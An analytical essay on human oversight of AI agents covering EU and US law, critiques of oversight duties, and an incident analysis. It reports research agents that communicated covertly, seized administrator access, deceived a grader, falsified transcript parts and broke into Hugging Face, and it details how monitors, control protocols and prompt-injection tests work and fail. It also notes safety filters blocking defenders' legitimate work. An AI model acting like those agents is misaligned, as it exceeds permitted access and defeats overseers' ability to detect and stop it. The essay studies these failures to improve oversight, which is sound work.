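Many agents fall outside Article 14, which applies only to high-risk systems. These are systems used in certain regulated products or in eight listed areas, such as education and the administration of justice. An agent that ranks job applicants is probably covered, while one that repairs a shop's billing software almost certainly is not. The boundary can be hard to draw. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI.

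They also doubt that agents can meet the requirements, because Article 14 assumes that people can understand an agent's behaviour as it happens and can halt or reverse its actions. This is a serious objection for fast agents and irreversible actions. But they go too far in arguing that kill switches only work for events specified beforehand. That is true of an automatic switch, but a person can press a stop button for a reason nobody foresaw.

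Article 14 does not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems less than a week before many of them were due to start. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates:

| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Those in the listed areas, such as employment and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
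| Those embedded in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Papers written before the change may still give August 2026 as the date. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* adds that some existing systems have a grace period. In general, a system already on the market when the rules start to apply has to comply only if its design later changes significantly.

The postponement was partly due to delays in the technical standards, which should explain how to comply. Gardhouse and colleagues expected them in the last quarter of 2026. Manheim and Homewood worry that the Act assumes human oversight works and leaves the standards bodies to define what would make it meaningful. They repeat the legal scholar Riikka Koulu's warning that a human in the loop could become an "empty procedural shell".

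### Models that never reach the market

Different rules apply to the models that agents run on. Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk". Their providers must evaluate them, reduce the risks, keep them secure and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. These obligations have applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

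The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports a gap in Article 55. The duties start once a company places a model on the market, but OpenAI says the main model behind the break-in was an internal research model it had never released. If so, Article 55 may not have required OpenAI to report what that model did.

The law is less clear than this suggests. Article 55 tells providers to assess risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its release, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. A model can also count as placed on the market without reaching a customer. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), this happens when a provider builds the model into its own AI system and puts that system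 into service. Some purely internal uses are exempt, but not if the model poses systemic risk. The Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use, so a developer that gives its staff a coding agent built on its newest model may already be covered.

However, the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market or put into service. A model that has only been evaluated arguably never left this stage. The gap therefore seems real for models under test, but much less certain for models that staff use every day. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, calls it an open question whether the Act covers internal use.

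The gap may also matter less for this incident. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the break-in too, and OpenAI had already released that model. Any duty to report serious incidents involving Sol could apply regardless of the other model's status.

Even where rules cover internal use, regulators struggle to check compliance. Customers and outside researchers can report problems with a released model, but nobody outside the company sees an internal one. Kwon and Casper found that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for risk management throughout a model's life, but requires detailed capability assessments only when the model is released externally. California's and New York's laws on advanced AI mention internal use, but neither defines how "extensively" a company must use a model before the rules apply. Kwon and Casper contrast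 this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data in real time.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

US federal law does not require AI developers to be able to shut down their models. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026 to change this. By 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

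The bill would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have to maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut down these systems, and report certain incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown. A company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

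Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company, not the government, would carry out any order, which might mean blocking some users, disabling one capability or cutting the model's computing power before shutting it down completely. Officials could check afterwards that the company had complied, but the order would be only as effective as the company's own controls.

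The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) cites the Hugging Face break-in as one of the problems the bill addresses. But the bill covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and the break-in began in a structured test. It also covers only systems offered to third parties, which would exclude the unreleased model. One reason to exempt tests is that developers need to provoke dangerous behaviour to study it, but the exemption could end once a model affects computers outside the test.

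Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027. Otherwise, supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers. President Trump threatened before the election to veto Democratic legislation, but AI is one of the few policy areas with support in both parties (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*).

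### Can a duty to oversee do harm?

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that they mostly relied on people for tasks that research suggests people cannot do reliably, such as judging the quality of an algorithm's advice and overriding it when it is wrong.

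He then argues that an ineffective check can be worse than none, because it gives governments a reason to adopt algorithms they would otherwise have rejected. Suppose a welfare office is considering software that wrongly cuts off some families' payments. Officials might reject the software if it made decisions alone but accept it if a caseworker had to approve each one. If the caseworker approves nearly everything, those families still lose their payments, and the office can claim that a person made each decision.

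Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review before adopting the algorithm. He does not conclude that algorithms should run unsupervised.

Anthropic's trial supports his claim that people are poor at this kind of checking. His claim about legitimacy is harder to test, because it depends on what organisations would have done without the requirement. The claim is more convincing for welfare decisions, where officials might well have refused full automation, than for coding agents, which many customers already run without approval prompts.

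Passi and Singh take their term for blamed overseers from Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). Elish argues that blaming overseers protects the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. Public discussion focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on how automation had left them with a confusing emergency and little practice at flying by hand.

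In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona while the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at her phone. Accident investigators blamed her inattention, but they also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about automation complacency. Uber had earlier reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. Vasquez had clearly failed at her job, but the way Uber designed that job made such a failure likely. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, while Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

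Permission prompts can put users of AI agents in a similar position. If a user approves a harmful command on her eightieth prompt of the day, the log will record that she authorised it. If she set a standing rule, she may have approved the command weeks earlier without ever seeing it. The company that designed the prompts can then cite her approval, although its own research may show that most people would have approved the command too.

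There is still a good case for keeping a legal duty of oversight. Without it, the agents would still be there, and people would still be blamed when something went wrong. The duty also helps staff who want better oversight, because an engineer who asks for a second reviewer or a slower launch can cite a legal requirement as well as the risk of an accident. In Rasmussen's terms, it counters the pressure to save money and effort.

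Some controls also have to exist before an emergency. Lieu points to June 2026, when the Commerce Department used an export-control directive over concerns about cyberattacks, and two of Anthropic's models went offline as a result. He argues that officials had to improvise with a trade instrument that offered no option between inaction and a global shutdown. His example is more relevant to the government's powers than to whether companies have working stop buttons. But the same reasoning applies to companies, which need logs and revocable credentials in place before an agent causes damage.

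Green's and Elish's objections therefore apply mainly to duties that a company can satisfy just by appointing an overseer. A better duty would require the company to show that its oversight works, and hold it responsible when it gives the overseer an impossible job. Manheim and Homewood similarly say that a human in the loop can provide real control, but only with deliberate design and a substantive argument that it works. Regulators and standards bodies could read the word "effectively" in Article 14 as requiring companies to show that their oversight works.

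### Evidence that an overseer is effective

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes the abilities overseers should have under Article 14, including interpreting outputs correctly and overriding decisions. A company could give an inspector training certificates and a photograph of a stop button, but neither would show that anyone notices and prevents harmful actions.

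A company would get much better evidence of whether its reviewers stop dangerous actions by planting harmless imitations of them in ordinary work. The imitations should be about as rare as real dangerous actions, and some should come late in a shift, when reviewers are least attentive. Reviewers can know that these tests happen but not when. The company should count a success only if the refusal would have taken effect before the harm. It also has to report how many ordinary actions that were harmless the reviewers refused.

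Testing reviewers realistically takes a lot of work. Suppose a regulator wants reviewers to catch at least 80% of dangerous actions, and a team catches 45 of 50 planted ones, or 90%. Chance alone could produce this result even if the team's true rate were as low as about 78%. If one action in 200 is planted, the team has to review 10,000 actions to see all 50. A team of 20 who each review 100 actions a day could do this in a week, while one person would need about five months. Planting a larger share of dangerous actions would make the test quicker, but reviewers catch more when dangers are common, so the test would overstate how many they catch in normal use.

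A good catch rate is not enough if most actions never reach a reviewer, so the company should also report what share of its agents' actions ran under a standing approval or with checks switched off. If an automated monitor works alongside the reviewers, the fair measure of the reviewers' contribution is how much more harm the two prevent together than the monitor would alone.

Records of real interventions can show whether overseers have the authority that Article 26 requires. An inspector could ask how often overseers stopped an agent, how often a manager overruled them, and what happened to them after a false alarm. A year without a stop proves little by itself, because the agent may have behaved well or nobody may have been watching. Planting actions that overseers should stop can help distinguish these two cases.

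Someone other than the provider should run these tests, or at least be able to repeat them. The company should repeat them whenever the agent or the reviewers' workload changes substantially. If most trained reviewers fail, the company should change the job or restrict what the agent can do, rather than blame whoever was on duty.

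## The Hugging Face incident of 2026 as a failure of the whole loop

OpenAI's staff noticed agents breaking their limits in late May 2026, on 27 June and on 5 July. As far as the company has disclosed, none of these discoveries led to a halt of more than about two days, and on 11 July the agents broke into Hugging Face. No single broken part explains this, so we need a method of analysis that covers people's decisions as well as equipment.

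### STPA and the process model

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards, developed by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson and her colleagues. It treats safety as a control problem, so it covers accidents that can happen even when every part works as designed. Older methods mostly look for parts that might break.

NASA probably lost its Mars Polar Lander this way in 1999. The jolt of the legs unfolding produced a brief signal that the software registered as touchdown, so it shut off the engines while the craft was still about 40 metres up. In STPA's terms, the software had a wrong process model, which is a controller's picture of the state of what it controls. Its control algorithm, the rule for choosing an action based on that picture, was reasonable, since engines should stop after landing.

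An analyst using STPA first lists the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. She then maps who controls what, through which actions and with what feedback. Next, she considers how each control action could be unsafe. There are four ways, and the shop's programmer could make all four mistakes with a simple stop command:

- She doesn't give the command when it is needed, and the agent keeps sending wrong invoices.
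- She gives it when it does harm, such as halfway through moving customer records.
- She gives it at the wrong time, three hours after the first wrong invoice.
- She keeps it in force for the wrong length of time, and the agent restarts before anyone has found the cause.

Finally, the analyst works out how each mistake could come about, for example through missing feedback or a wrong process model.

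In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues turn this into a checklist for AI. They go through the loop part by part for a simple case in which people control a process that contains an AI system. One entry describes an AI system that obeys a stop command only when doing so doesn't interfere with its own goals. Another describes overseers who have no adequate safety limits to enforce, because AI has developed faster than regulation. Barrett and colleagues expect wrong timing and wrong duration to be especially hard to avoid, since an AI system can act much faster than the people controlling it.

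They did not compare STPA with other methods, and they acknowledge that no such method can guarantee finding every hazard. They also leave out management layers and interactions between agents. Both were central to the Hugging Face incident, so their checklist covers only part of what happened. Leveson's full method allows for several controllers at different levels, each with its own process model. STPA is meant to be used before an accident, but her companion method for investigating accidents, CAST, uses the same concepts.

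### The record of what overseers saw and did

Almost everything known about OpenAI's decisions comes from OpenAI, mainly from a technical report and a blog post published on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers why the agents acted as they did, but not the company's own investigation or its planned remedies. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI and did not check the claims in its report. They took no payment but accepted free use of its models, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. More may emerge from legal proceedings. According to Axios, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and other states asked it to preserve documents.

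The table sorts the faults by where they occurred in the loop. In a fault of sensing, nobody receives the information. In a fault of understanding, somebody receives it but draws the wrong conclusion. In a fault of authority, somebody sees a danger but lacks the power, or a clear duty, to act on it. In a fault of timing, the right action comes too late or ends too soon, and in a fault of actuation, a decision doesn't take full effect.

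| Date (2026) | What overseers saw, decided or did | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Authority or understanding |
| 27 June | Responders trace an alert to an evaluation, and on-call staff advise that it need not stop | Understanding |
| 5–7 July | Responders find a serious compromise and repair the affected service, and evaluations resume | Understanding, and timing (the halt ends too soon) |
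| 8–18 July | OpenAI reports no alert. Agents breach Hugging Face on 11–13 July, and Hugging Face discloses this on 16 July | Sensing |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer concerned about its own data | Understanding |
| 19 July | An alert arrives at 12:03 UTC, and staff start stopping the runs at 17:37 | Timing |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in and tells Hugging Face | None |
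| 20–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the evaluation and the models in stages | Actuation |

### Two warnings before July

The message board started in mid-May, during training on ordinary tasks. In one task, an agent left a note asking for a file it needed but could not get. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using the board, along with cases of disallowed internet access, so the sensor worked at least in part.

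OpenAI has not disclosed what the team concluded or whether it could have halted the training. The team may have misunderstood the activity and thought it was harmless, or it may have been worried but had nobody to tell, which would be a failure of authority. Some evidence points to a failure of authority, because the leaders handling the July compromise still didn't know about the message board. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it, which suggests that not everyone knew these things in May.

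The delay also affected what the model learned. The research model that later drove the break-in was in training while the message board existed. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the model and found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had risen sharply as training went on. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, so stopping in May might have changed how the model was inclined to act in July. By July it was too late for a stop to do that.

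On 27 June, a cybersecurity monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network. The responders got most of the facts right. They traced the activity to ExploitGym, an evaluation of hacking ability, and saw that its agents were using the message board and moving through the network. The on-call staff then advised that nobody needed to stop the evaluation.

OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. Most likely, the alert seemed explained once it was traced to an evaluation. Security staff mostly look for intruders, and a hacking test is supposed to produce behaviour that resembles an attack, so an alert from the company's own test can look like a false alarm. But OpenAI intended each agent to attack only its assigned target, alone and in isolation, and the responders had found agents sharing messages and moving through the company's network. They apparently still believed the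 test was contained, although the alert was good evidence that it wasn't.

In STPA's terms, nobody gave a control action when it was needed. The control algorithm may have been wrong too. A rule such as "stop if there is an intruder" would have led even someone who understood the situation perfectly to the wrong decision. OpenAI has since acknowledged that misbehaviour by agents doesn't always fit the usual categories of security incident.

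Stopping that one run would mainly have given the staff a reason to investigate further. It would probably not have prevented the break-in, because the message board was on a service that many other agents shared. The agents had gained administrator-level access to that service the day before, and OpenAI discovered this only on 5 July.

OpenAI writes in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the blog post it published the same day, that they "should" have. Only the second wording admits a mistake, and it fits the record better.

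### A restart after two days

The agents used the shared service so heavily that it crashed late on 4 July. An alert followed on 5 July, and while restoring the service, staff found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI learned of the compromise largely because the service had crashed. If the agents had used it less heavily, they might have kept their access for longer.

This time the responders acted quickly. They took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials, and a rebuilt version was online about five and a half hours after they opened the incident. They closed the weaknesses they knew of, and on 6 July OpenAI reported one to the software's maker. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents had regained access to the internet.

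The halt was the right action but ended too soon. Two days might have been enough if faulty software had been the whole problem. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or the significance of agents communicating with one another. They seem to have treated the compromise as a software flaw that a repair would remove. Colleagues who had seen the message board had evidence that agents were looking for flaws and telling each other what they found, so repairing one flaw would do little to stop them from finding another.

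By 5 July, people at OpenAI had seen agents exchanging messages, reaching the internet without permission and holding administrator-level access. OpenAI's account does not mention anyone who had connected all three observations. Each person's process model may have been reasonable given what they had seen, but the company as a whole had enough information to do better.

OpenAI says it is drafting rules that would require escalation when agents coordinate without authorisation. Under such a rule, the leaders would probably have learned of the message board by 27 June. They would still have had to decide whether to keep the evaluations off until somebody had explained the agents' behaviour, which could have taken weeks and delayed research.

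### The victim's information and the developer's stop button

OpenAI reports no alert between 5 July and 19 July. On 9 July, its network controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet, but the company does not mention anyone investigating. A blocked attempt shows that an agent is trying to leave its permitted area and may try again.

Hugging Face had detected the intrusion by 13 July. It knew that an AI agent had attacked it, but not whose agent it was. On 16 July it wrote that the agent might be running on a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or on an unrestricted model that anybody can download. Hugging Face could block the agents from its own systems, but it couldn't stop them from running. OpenAI had that ability but didn't know what the agents had done. On 17 July OpenAI, evidently seeing itself as a possible victim, contacted Hugging Face to find out whether the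 break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that at least a week passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's realisation that its own models were responsible. By then, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI. OpenAI later disclosed that disallowed activity had first been seen in late May, nearly eight weeks before that realisation.

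Other companies' safeguards also hindered Hugging Face's response. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish defenders from attackers. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers. Blocking these requests is the clearest example in this incident of a control action that does harm when given. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted security teams wider access to its models (OpenAI, 2026).

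### Ten days to stop everything

In the five and a half hours between the alert of 19 July and the first stops, agents read 956 stored secrets. These included credentials for OpenAI's cybersecurity monitoring tool, so the delay put that tool at risk.

There are some mitigating circumstances. The alert arrived at about 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based, and the alerts of 27 June and 5 July had also fallen on weekends. The staff first had to work out that the activity came from an evaluation, and nothing yet linked it to Hugging Face. But they didn't need that link to justify stopping the agents, because the agents were already attacking OpenAI's own network.

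In the first hours of 20 July, responders disabled 311 software repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They also found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after the break-in and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. These facts connected the two cases. OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face found the server name, so it is unclear whether the two companies could have made the connection when they spoke on 17 July.

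OpenAI blocked the evaluation from running on 20 July. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work involving the family of research models had stopped, and the company had locked away the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it. It then identified another, little-used version from the same family and shut it down on 29 July.

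Some of these stages were probably sensible, since investigators needed to preserve evidence and the most dangerous activity had to stop first. The last stage is harder to defend, because on 23 July OpenAI had incorrect reports that every model in the family had stopped. It evidently lacked a complete list of where those models were running, so a sensing fault caused the actuation fault. OpenAI is developing tools that find and halt evaluations across the company by type of workload, agent or task. These should help, as long as every workload is labelled correctly.

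### Whether the missing monitors would have prevented the breach

Before the incident, OpenAI already had automated monitors reading its models' chains of thought in many of its largest training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents, but not in these evaluations. According to OpenAI, the monitoring system it had deployed by late August would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face early on 11 July. That page would have come more than nine days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop the agents.

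The claim that monitors would have noticed something is quite credible. OpenAI says that the models wrote very openly in their reasoning about their attempts to deceive the evaluation's automated grader. Wijk and colleagues, working from about 1,300 transcripts, found agents that recognised the attack was outside their assigned task and joined it anyway. A monitor could have read the same text. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained small falsified parts, but OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors see.

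However, OpenAI judged its own system in hindsight, after using the incident to tune the monitors in its review, and it has not published how many harmless runs the system would have flagged. False alarms are a particular problem in hacking evaluations because legitimate work looks like an attack. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If the monitor had wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of 20,000 agents, staff would have had to review 20 false alerts as well as the real one. A fairer test would run the early July version of the monitors on a mixture of these evaluations and ordinary ones, and have reviewers judge the alerts without knowing which kind of evaluation each came from.

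An alert also prevents nothing until somebody acts on it. On 27 June, a different monitoring tool worked and people investigated, but the evaluation continued. Suppose the monitors had a 95% chance of catching the activity in time, and the staff had a 50% chance of responding by stopping all the agents involved. Together, they would have had a less than 50% chance of preventing the breach. OpenAI's later 30-minute rule for severe alerts should greatly improve the odds that staff respond in this way. The company's claim is therefore better evidence for its August arrangements as a whole, including that rule, than for what monitors alone would have achieved in July.

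OpenAI now requires these monitors whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. For models in the same class as Astra, it requires them for all tool use.

### The deliberately reduced safeguards

A fair objection is that the incident shows little about AI agents in normal use, because OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on purpose. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI wrote that it had "intentionally not enabled" the safeguards it uses for released models, because it wanted to measure the tested models' hacking ability. The test could not have measured that ability if the models had refused to hack.

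OpenAI later tested how much these conditions matter by evaluating how readily a model compromises computer systems outside its task. It found that this tendency can fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model runs with ChatGPT's normal harness and system prompt (the standing instructions that a company gives its model). It makes sense that a model behaves better when its instructions tell it to stay within bounds, but OpenAI doesn't report the underlying rates. In one passage of its technical report, OpenAI also calls the experiments "preliminary" and says they used the harness of Codex, its coding agent, while in another passage and in the blog post it says they used ChatGPT's.

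Even a hundredfold reduction can leave a large risk when a company runs many agents. If 5% of runs went out of bounds without the safeguards and 0.05% did with them, the chance of at least one such run in 1,000 would still be about 39%. In July, one such run could have been enough, because the agents shared what they found. But with the safeguards, most of the agents would have been less willing to join in, which might have kept the attack from growing. A system prompt is also an instruction, not an enforced limit, and customers who build their own harness may not use OpenAI's prompt.

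The objection is weaker for the overseers. The first messages between agents appeared during training on ordinary tasks, so the reduced safeguards of a hacking test cannot explain why nobody acted on the warning in May. The test's purpose also didn't require OpenAI to leave its monitors off, since a monitor that only reads a model's reasoning doesn't make the model worse at hacking, and removing other protections was a good reason to watch the agents more closely. OpenAI says it had focused its monitoring on internal coding work instead of research workloads, which sounds like a planning oversight rather than a condition of the experiment.

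### How representative the incident is

In its technical report, OpenAI describes the incident as "an outlier scenario involving a rare and unexpected confluence of events". It lists three: the evaluation contained impossible tasks, the models persisted for a long time, and messages from other agents drew them away from their goals. OpenAI also gave some agents far more computation for reasoning than its products allow. By 28 July, its review had found no other activity of similar severity or scale.

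The three conditions were not independent, though. Of the evaluation's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Persistent agents with impossible tasks looked for other ways to succeed, which led them to each other. If each of the three conditions occurred independently in one evaluation in 10, all three would coincide in one in 1,000. But if impossible tasks occur in one evaluation in 10, and each condition has a 50% chance of leading to the next, all three occur in one in 40.

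Impossible tasks are also hard to avoid. The evaluation's creators had warned that some of its tasks might be impossible, and OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot easily ensure that every training task has a proper solution. Companies train agents to be persistent because customers want them to finish long tasks. According to Axios, Anthropic and Meta have both disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing before release. These cases were smaller, but they suggest that the problem is not limited to one company.

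OpenAI does not expect the incident to remain an outlier. Its statement of 21 July predicted that such incidents would become more common as capable models spread, and its blog post calls this one a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls it a major warning shot and perhaps the last one. Researchers warn in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

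The attack may well have been exceptional, but the staff's mistakes were familiar, and that matters more for human oversight. They accepted a convenient explanation for an alert, failed to pass on what they knew, and restarted a system before understanding what had gone wrong. Knight Capital's staff made similar mistakes in 2012, with no AI agents involved, when they ignored warning emails and misread a fault.

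One incident cannot show how common such mistakes are among people who oversee AI agents. The public hears about alerts that were followed by a break-in, but rarely about those that led somebody to stop an agent in time. No AI company has published how many serious alerts its staff receive and how often they stop the work in response, so outsiders cannot tell whether the decision of 27 June was typical or unusually bad.

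## Automated checks and limits set in advance

Automated monitors and limits set in advance make oversight depend less on a person staying alert while an agent works. People still have to choose the limits and decide what the monitor should block.

### How a monitor reviews a tool call

Suppose the programmer asks her billing agent to clear out some old test invoices, and the agent asks to run a command that would delete a whole folder from a shared server. In Claude Code's auto mode, as Anthropic described it in March 2026, the harness sorts such requests before any reach the monitor. Tool calls that only read or search go ahead. So do edits to files inside the project, because version control keeps every earlier version and she can restore them. Her narrower standing rules still apply. Everything else, including the deletion, goes to the monitor.

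The monitor is a language model that first gives a one-word answer, with instructions to block the command if in doubt. If the model allows the command, the command runs. Otherwise, the model checks the request again and writes out its reasoning before deciding. Most requests need only the quick first check, which saves computing power.

The monitor has to judge whether the user authorised the action, which is a stricter test than whether it would help with her task. The programmer never mentioned the shared server, so the monitor should block the deletion. In an example from Anthropic, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, although it might have belonged to somebody else.

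The monitor receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because they could persuade the monitor, and the results of earlier tool calls because they may contain malicious text. In tests, the monitor did worse when it received both. However, without them it sometimes can't tell whether the agent looked up a detail, such as a folder's name, or invented it. Such a monitor still works when a model's chain of thought reveals little, but it can't detect a bad intention behind an action that looks ordinary.

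When the monitor blocks an action, the agent usually keeps working. It receives the reason for the refusal, then looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If it is running without a screen where it can ask, it shuts down instead. The monitor never approves some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service. For those, Anthropic requires the user to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

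In OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, the monitor reviews only requests to act outside the sandbox. According to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), the sandbox's limits are the same as under manual approval, and only the reviewer changes. In the paper's snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company, the agent took 9,280 within the sandbox. Under manual approval, the user would have had to review the other 720. The monitor approved 713 of these and refused seven. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after three it stopped to ask the user.

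### Harm in real sessions

The main evidence on harm in ordinary use is Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions on a scale from 0 to 10, where overwriting a scratch file scored 0 and leaking a company's entire source code could score 10. Serious harm meant a score of at least 7, such as for deleting rows from a live database. Auto mode had the lower rate of harm at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

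This is encouraging, but users chose their own mode instead of being randomly assigned one. Someone working on a live database may keep manual approval because mistakes there are serious. Manual sessions would then contain more serious harm even if both checks worked equally well.

Looking only at flagged sessions can also make serious harm seem rarer in one mode when it is equally common in both. Suppose there are 100,000 sessions in each mode, and 63 in each contain serious harm. If the safety systems flag 1,000 manual sessions, including all 63 harmful ones, the rate among flagged sessions is 6.3%. If they flag 2,625 auto mode sessions, again including all 63, the rate is 2.4%. They might flag more in auto mode because attempts that the monitor blocked also look suspicious. Anthropic has not published how many sessions it flagged in each mode, so outsiders cannot rule this out.

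The comparison could also understate the monitor's benefit. Agents work for longer between interruptions in auto mode, so a session may contain more actions and more chances for harm. But some of the improvement may have little to do with the monitor's judgement, because auto mode also suspends the broadest standing rules.

Anthropic sets the default mode, so it could fairly easily run a proper trial by assigning new users one of the two modes at random and grading a random sample of all their sessions. Some users would switch modes, but comparing the groups by the mode they were first assigned would still show the effect of the default.

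### Staged attacks

Apollo also spent two weeks working with Anthropic, inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic improved the monitor, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. Apollo then tested the improved monitor on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

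Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic could study some of these attacks while improving the monitor, so the result on the unseen set is better evidence that the improvement will carry over to new attacks. Neither rate applies to everyday work, because Apollo built the attacks to find the monitor's weaknesses, and Anthropic says they are more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

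Another outside company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which an attacker plants malicious instructions in material an agent reads. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's auto-review. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with permission checks bypassed, or less than once in 720 attempts, so the test shows very little about what the monitor adds.

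### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms if dangerous actions are rare. As an illustration, suppose that 1 action in 10,000 is dangerous, and that the monitor blocks 89% of dangerous actions, as in the trial. In a test on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, Anthropic found that the monitor blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. Over a million actions, these rates would give:

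| | Monitor blocks | Monitor allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions | 89 | 11 | 100 |
| Harmless actions | about 4,000 | about 995,900 | 999,900 |

Only about 2% of the blocks would be correct. Catching all 100 dangerous actions would raise this share only to 2.4%, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth of its current level would raise it to 18%. The rate of 1 dangerous action in 10,000 is invented, and the other two rates come from separate tests published five months apart, so the table shows only the rough size of the problem.

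Anthropic's monitor checks suspicious actions twice to reduce false alarms. The first, quick check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. The second check removes most of these false alarms, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the first had caught. On a set of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted, adding the second check raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%.

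False alarms also make it harder to tell whether a monitor is useful. Anthropic cites blocks in about 10% of Gusto's sessions as evidence that the monitor is "doing real work". But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless tool calls has about a 10% chance of at least one block. False alarms could therefore account for almost all of Gusto's figure.

Most of these alarms do little harm if the agent finds another way and never has to ask the user. When it does ask, the user has more reason to read carefully than with an ordinary permission prompt, because in the illustration about 1 blocked action in 46 is dangerous, compared with 1 in 10,000 of all actions. Dangerous actions are still rare enough for users to miss, since Wolfe's volunteers missed 30% of targets that appeared in 1 picture in 100. A user who finds that 45 out of 46 blocks were mistaken may also start overruling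 them by habit.

### What a monitor misses, and who checks it

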